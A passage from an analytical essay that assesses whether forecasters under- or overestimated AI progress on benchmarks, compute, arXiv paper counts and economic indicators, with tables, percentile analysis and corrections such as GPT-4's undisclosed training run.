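Respondents underestimated the top Cybench score by 20 points and overestimated the top SWE-bench Verified score by seven. Based on respondents' explanations, Epoch AI thought that some had not extended the existing trend on Cybench. Others had expected AI companies to avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test. Reporting was also a problem for the SQuAD2.0 and WikiSQL forecasts, but on Cybench the companies published the scores that forecasters had expected them to withhold. On SWE-bench Verified, some had reasoned that scores usually approach the maximum quickly once they start to climb, but they stopped about ten points short of the ceiling these respondents expected.

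FrontierMath shows how much a forecast can depend on the latest record. OpenAI's o3 model raised the best score from 2% to about 24% while the survey was open. The median forecast was about 30% below the eventual result before that and about 10% above it afterwards. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, from one of the groups behind the survey, describes the combined forecasts for 2025 as about right on benchmarks. However, the survey's respondents were unusually bullish volunteers, so their good results don't show that forecasters in general had stopped underestimating progress.

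Evidence from 2026 suggests that forecasters underestimated progress. The research group METR measures the length of software tasks, in hours of human expert work, that an AI system can complete with a given success rate. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) describes a survey in April and May 2026 that asked a panel how long the tasks completed with 80% success would be by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Most of the rise that forecasters expected over eight months had happened in under three weeks. *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) reports a similar error on METR's 50% measure, where a forecast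 made in mid-January for the whole year already looked clearly too conservative by early March.

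## Did forecasters overestimate compute, papers and economic growth?

Forecasters clearly overestimated the number of papers. The official answers to the compute questions were also lower than forecast, but much of the gap comes from a price spike, supercomputers whose owners kept them off the public list, and a training run that OpenAI had not yet announced. Forecasts of economic indicators were about right until the stock market fell in 2022.

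The raw counts strongly suggest that forecasters overestimated compute and papers. Of the 10 compute outcomes, 8 were below the median forecast, as were 15 of the 17 paper counts. If each outcome had an even chance of landing on either side, a result this lopsided would occur by chance about once in 18 tries for compute and once in 850 for papers.

Many of the misses were also large. Across compute, papers and economic indicators, 11 of 37 outcomes fell below the forecast's 10th percentile, where about four should have. Prieto writes that when a forecast was too high, the outcome was more likely to fall below the 10th percentile than between the 10th and the 50th. The published percentiles don't support this, since 14 outcomes over the whole tournament fell below the 10th percentile and 24 fell between the 10th and the 50th.

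### Graphics cards

Two questions were about graphics-card performance per dollar, measured by G3D Mark, a score from a test of 3D graphics. The median forecasts were 62.9 for June 2021 and 68.8 for January 2022. The actual values were 40.8 and 23.2, so the January forecast was about three times the actual value.

The 43% fall in seven months must have come from changes in prices or in which cards were on sale, since cards do not get slower. Prieto blamed supply chain disruption after the pandemic and demand from cryptocurrency miners, who use the same cards, and considered both causes temporary.

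The growth that forecasters expected was modest. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* covers 470 cards released between 2006 and 2021 and finds that computing speed per dollar doubled about every two and a half years. At that rate, performance per dollar would rise by about 18% in seven months. The two medians imply a rise of 9%. (Epoch AI measured arithmetic speed rather than graphics scores, so the comparison is loose.)

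The forecasters' main mistake was overconfidence. On Metaculus' question *What will be the average top price performance*, the middle half of the community prediction for June 2021 ran only from 60.8 to 67.6. For January 2022, the community gave a 2% chance to an answer below 40, the bottom of the allowed range, and Metaculus resolved the question as below 40.

The spike ended. The next answer in the same Metaculus series, for a later date, was 80.1, higher than forecasters had expected for January 2022. Used cards fell below their retail price by the end of May 2022, according to the Metaculus question *When will used/pre-owned RTX30 series Nvidia GPUs suitable for deep learning sell* (NavinF, 2022). Forecasters had missed the spike, and the few people who forecast on that question then expected prices to stay above retail until August 2023, more than a year too long.

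Both questions reflect the same shock to consumer prices, so they are poor evidence that forecasters generally expect too much computing power.

### Supercomputers

Six questions were about TOP500, which ranks machines by how fast they solve a large set of linear equations. Three were about the combined speed of all 500 machines in exaflops, or billions of billions of operations a second. The official totals come from TOP500's summaries of each list: TOP500 (2021) for June 2021, *Highlights* (2021) for November 2021, and the June and November editions of *Highlights* (2022) for 2022.

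| List | Median forecast (exaflops) | Official total | Outcome percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | 3.17 | 2.79 | 20 |
| November 2021 | 3.95 | 3.04 | 7 |
| June 2022 | – | 4.40 | – |
| November 2022 | 5.42 | 4.86 | 22 |

The latest total that forecasters could see was 2.43, from November 2020. They expected it to grow by about 63% in one year and 123% in two. It grew by 25% in the first year and had exactly doubled after two. Most of the shortfall in November 2021 was therefore due to growth coming later than expected, and the total on the next list was above the median forecast for November 2021.

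The delay was due to a single machine, the American supercomputer Frontier. It entered the list in June 2022 at 1.10 exaflops, most of that list's increase of 1.36. The Next Platform (2021) complained that Frontier had missed the November 2021 list. If it had been ready, the November total would have been about 4.14, above the median forecast instead of at the 7th percentile of the forecast.

The Next Platform also complained that China had run the ranking test on two supercomputers that appeared on neither list that year. TOP500's *Still waiting for exascale* mentions reports of several Chinese systems at about one exaflop, but says nobody had submitted results for them. A year later, HPCwire counted at least two such machines missing from the November 2022 list and thought the likely reason was tension between the United States and China.

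If those two machines had added one exaflop each, the November 2022 total would have been about 6.9 exaflops, above the forecast's 75th percentile of 6.17. Forecasters were asked about the list, so it is fair to score them against the official total, but that total understates how fast the world was building supercomputers.

The missing machines also affect two questions about the American share of the list's computing power. The share was 30.55% in June 2021 and 43.74% in November 2022, both above the forecast median. If the list had included two more exaflops from China, the November 2022 share would have been about 31%, below the forecast's 25th percentile. A country's share can rise because a rival stops reporting, so these questions don't measure progress and are poor evidence for or against a bias.

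Prieto objected more broadly to the TOP500 questions because these machines mostly run numerical simulations rather than train AI, and some of the fastest have no graphics chips. Data Center Dynamics' *Fugaku remains world's fastest supercomputer in latest Top500* confirms that Fugaku, the Japanese machine that led the list throughout 2021, has none. Only 147 of the 500 machines used accelerators (graphics chips or similar add-ons) in June 2021, and TOP500's *Highlights* (2022) gives 179 for November 2022.

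The objection holds for most of the list, though the two kinds of computing overlap. Fugaku can exceed one exaflop at the lower numerical precision that machine learning often uses, but the ranking does not measure whether it is used for AI.

Without the questions on graphics cards and the American share, six compute questions remain, and all six outcomes are still below the median. These six questions effectively cover three measures, since three are about the same TOP500 total at different dates, two are about the largest training run, and one is about the speed of the top machine (1.28 exaflops expected, 1.10 achieved). The odds of every outcome falling below the median by chance are therefore closer to one in eight than to the one in 64 expected if all six were independent.

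### The largest training run

Of the compute questions, only those on training are directly about AI. The forecast for January 2022 was fairly close. Its quartiles put the outcome at about the 43rd percentile, which is inconsistent with the published figure of the 12th.

For February 2023, the median forecast for the largest run was 57,278 petaFLOPS-days, and the middle half of the forecast distribution ranged from 26,933 to 116,672. Metaculus resolved the question at 31,713, the 29th percentile of that distribution. By that figure, the median forecast was nearly twice the size of the actual largest run.

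But OpenAI had already trained a much larger model. The system card in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) dates the end of GPT-4's training to August 2022, six months before the date in the question. OpenAI announced the model in March 2023, one month after that date, and did not disclose how much compute it had used. In October 2023, Metaculus settled a separate question, *How many FLOPS will be used to train GPT-4* (Tamay, 2022), at 2.1 × 10^25 operations. In the tournament's units, this is

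2.1 × 10^25 / (8.64 × 10^19) ≈ 243,000 petaFLOPS-days,

or nearly eight times the official answer and twice the forecast's 75th percentile.

On a logarithmic scale, the forecast was close to a bell curve. A bell curve fitted to its median and 75th percentile puts the official answer at the 29th percentile, which matches the published figure, and GPT-4 at about the 91st. The forecast was therefore somewhat too high compared with the official answer, but would be far too low if GPT-4 were included.

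The figure for GPT-4 is an estimate, and the conclusion depends on how wrong it could be. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* lists the error bands used by Epoch AI, the research group that keeps the main public database of training compute. They are a factor of 3 either way for estimates Epoch AI calls "confident", 10 for "likely" and 31 for "speculative". If the true figure were a third of 243,000, it would still be well above the median forecast, but a tenth would be below even the official answer.

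An error that large seems unlikely. Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* estimates that training Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus took 1.6 × 10^25 operations, similar to GPT-4. That would be about 185,000 petaFLOPS-days, again above the 75th percentile. Epoch AI inferred the figure from benchmark scores and rates it as low-precision, so it adds only modest support.

The question's title refers to the maximum compute "ever used" by the date, which, read literally, includes training that nobody outside a company knew about. Metaculus could only count runs with a public estimate, and GPT-4 didn't have one in February 2023. The official overestimate therefore mostly reflects what AI companies had disclosed by then. On the separate GPT-4 question, the community forecast was 1.3 × 10^25 operations, about 40% below the eventual answer.

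This change weakens the overall compute result. Placing GPT-4 at the 91st percentile and correcting the January 2022 figure to 43 raises the mean for the 10 compute questions from 24 to about 34, with a 95% interval of 12 to 55. The interval now includes 50, even with both graphics-card questions left in.

### Papers

The paper forecasts were too high, with no comparable mitigating factor. One question asked how many papers on natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language, would appear on arXiv between 14 January 2021 and 14 January 2022. The median forecast was 9,582, and the middle half of the forecast distribution ran from 9,142 to 10,083. The actual count was 8,066, at the 2nd percentile of that distribution. The question closed in March 2021, nearly two months into the period it covered.

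Prieto noted that forecasters had bet on exponential growth continuing, but that growth was surprisingly weak compared with earlier years. The same happened in the other large fields. The growth rates in this table come from subtracting each one-year count from the two-year count, and are rough because the two periods start a month apart.

| Field | Year to January 2022, forecast → actual | Two years to February 2023, forecast → actual | Growth in the later year, forecast → actual |
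|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 19,667 → 17,249 | 44,676 → 37,123 | 27% → 15% |
| Natural language processing | 9,582 → 8,066 | 21,083 → 17,199 | 20% → 13% |
| Reinforcement learning | 4,015 → 3,375 | 8,769 → 7,202 | 18% → 13% |

Research output kept growing at a healthy rate in all three, but forecasters overestimated both the level for the coming year and the growth after it.

The nine questions about these fields have a mean percentile of 8. The other eight have a mean of 39 and covered much smaller subjects: AI safety and interpretability, learning from few examples, and systems that combine several kinds of data, such as text and images. For example, forecasters predicted 576 safety and interpretability papers for the year to January 2022, and 560 appeared. The bias was therefore concentrated in the established fields, where forecasters could extrapolate from a long record of rapid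 growth.

Counting each of the six subjects once gives a mean of 24 and an interval of 5 to 43. Unlike the benchmark result, this result holds under the stricter count without leaving anything out.

Prieto's own objection was that counts over about six months may depend more on conference deadlines than on underlying growth, since researchers tend to post papers around the time they submit them. But this applies only to the June 2021 questions, where the bias was weakest. A period of one or two years includes every annual conference the same number of times. Even for the June 2021 questions, the six-month counts were 44% to 49% of the counts for the year to January 2022, so the time of year seems to have mattered little.

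The bias was larger for forecasts made further ahead. The mean percentile was 34 for June 2021, 20 for January 2022 and 13 for February 2023. For the five subjects with questions at all three dates, the means were 31, 15 and 13, so most of the drop came between the first two dates.

Compounding explains why forecasts become worse with distance. If forecasters expect papers to grow at a yearly rate G and the true rate is g, then after t years their estimate of the yearly output is too high by a factor of

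((1 + G) / (1 + g))^t.

With G at 27% and g at 15%, as in computer vision, this is 10% after one year and 22% after two. The June 2021 forecasters had another advantage, because a third of their six-month period had passed before the questions closed.

Forecasters may not overestimate every later paper count. Metaculus (2020) asked forecasters how many papers on learning from few examples would appear over the seven years to January 2027. When forecasting closed in February 2025, the community's estimate was above 20,000, the top of the allowed range. At the average pace of the two years to February 2023, only about 14,000 papers would appear in seven years. The question is due to resolve at the end of December 2026.

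### Economic indicators

The ten economic questions cover six measures. The table gives the median forecast, the answer and, in brackets, the outcome percentile.

| Measure | Early to mid-2021 | Late 2021 to January 2022 | Late 2022 to February 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software and information services, % of US GDP | 3.04 → 3.09 (64) | 3.17 → 3.22 (61) | 3.29 → 3.13 (19) |
| Technology and communications firms, % of the S&P 500 | 39.20 → 39.16 (49) | 39.17 → 38.35 (35) | – |
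| IGM, a fund of technology shares, price in dollars | 387 → 393 (59) | – | 461 → 281 (4) |
| Alphabet's market value, trillions of dollars | – | – | 1.84 → 1.05 (1) |
| US production index for semiconductors and related parts | 199.8 → 198.8 (35) | – | – |
| Change in average automation of key US professions | – | 1.75 → 1.31 (45) | – |
| Mean percentile | 52 | 47 | 8 |

The average error is consistent with no bias, both over the ten questions and over the six measures, where the interval runs from 16 to 52. The forecasts were very good up to January 2022. Nearly all the overestimate comes from three answers for late 2022 and February 2023, and the two largest misses were forecasts of share prices.

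Alphabet, Google's parent company, was worth about $1.46 trillion when forecasting closed in April 2021. The median forecast for February 2023 implied growth of about 12% or 13% a year, which Prieto found surprisingly bullish even before allowing for the market slump of 2022. The technology fund fell in the same slump. The 2023 question about it used prices in 2019 dollars, so the high inflation of those years lowered the answer further.

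Leaving out these two questions raises the economic mean from 37 to 46. Forecasters failed to allow for a bad year in the markets, but a fall in technology shares as a group is weak evidence about AI, because in early 2021 the value of these companies depended mostly on advertising, devices, ordinary software and interest rates.

### Did benchmarks outrun AI's real-world effect?

Prieto suggested that the biases might differ because AI is improving surprisingly fast on well-defined tests, while the attention it gets and its effect on the world have not kept up. The paper counts would then measure attention, and the economic figures would measure effect.

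The mean percentile was higher for benchmarks than for papers at all three dates, so differences in how far ahead the forecasts were made don't fully explain the contrast.

However, Prieto doubted the idea, partly because it was unclear how some of the other measures related to AI progress. The economic questions seem to me the weakest part of the argument, though the same doubt applies to supercomputers.

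Software and information services made up 3.09% to 3.22% of American GDP throughout, and AI could have become much more useful without visibly changing that share. The question that came closest to measuring AI's real-world effect was about the automation of key professions, and its outcome was near the middle of the forecast.

Prieto also questioned the timing, because most of the questions resolved before, or very soon after, OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. The last questions were for 14 February 2023, when ChatGPT was 11 weeks old. The data therefore end as public attention to AI was rising sharply, and cannot show whether AI's economic effect lagged behind that attention afterwards.

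The reasoning also has a gap, because the low percentile for papers and the high one for benchmarks show how results compared with forecasts, not how fast paper counts or benchmark scores grew. The number of computer vision papers grew by about 15% in a year, but that result landed at the 4th percentile because forecasters had expected 27%.

Forecasting habits explain the contrast at least as well. Forecasters assumed the number of papers would keep rising steeply when its growth was slowing, and they predicted benchmark scores a few months ahead that were too close to the current record. Both habits would produce the biases that Prieto found, whether or not AI's effect on the world was keeping up with its test scores.
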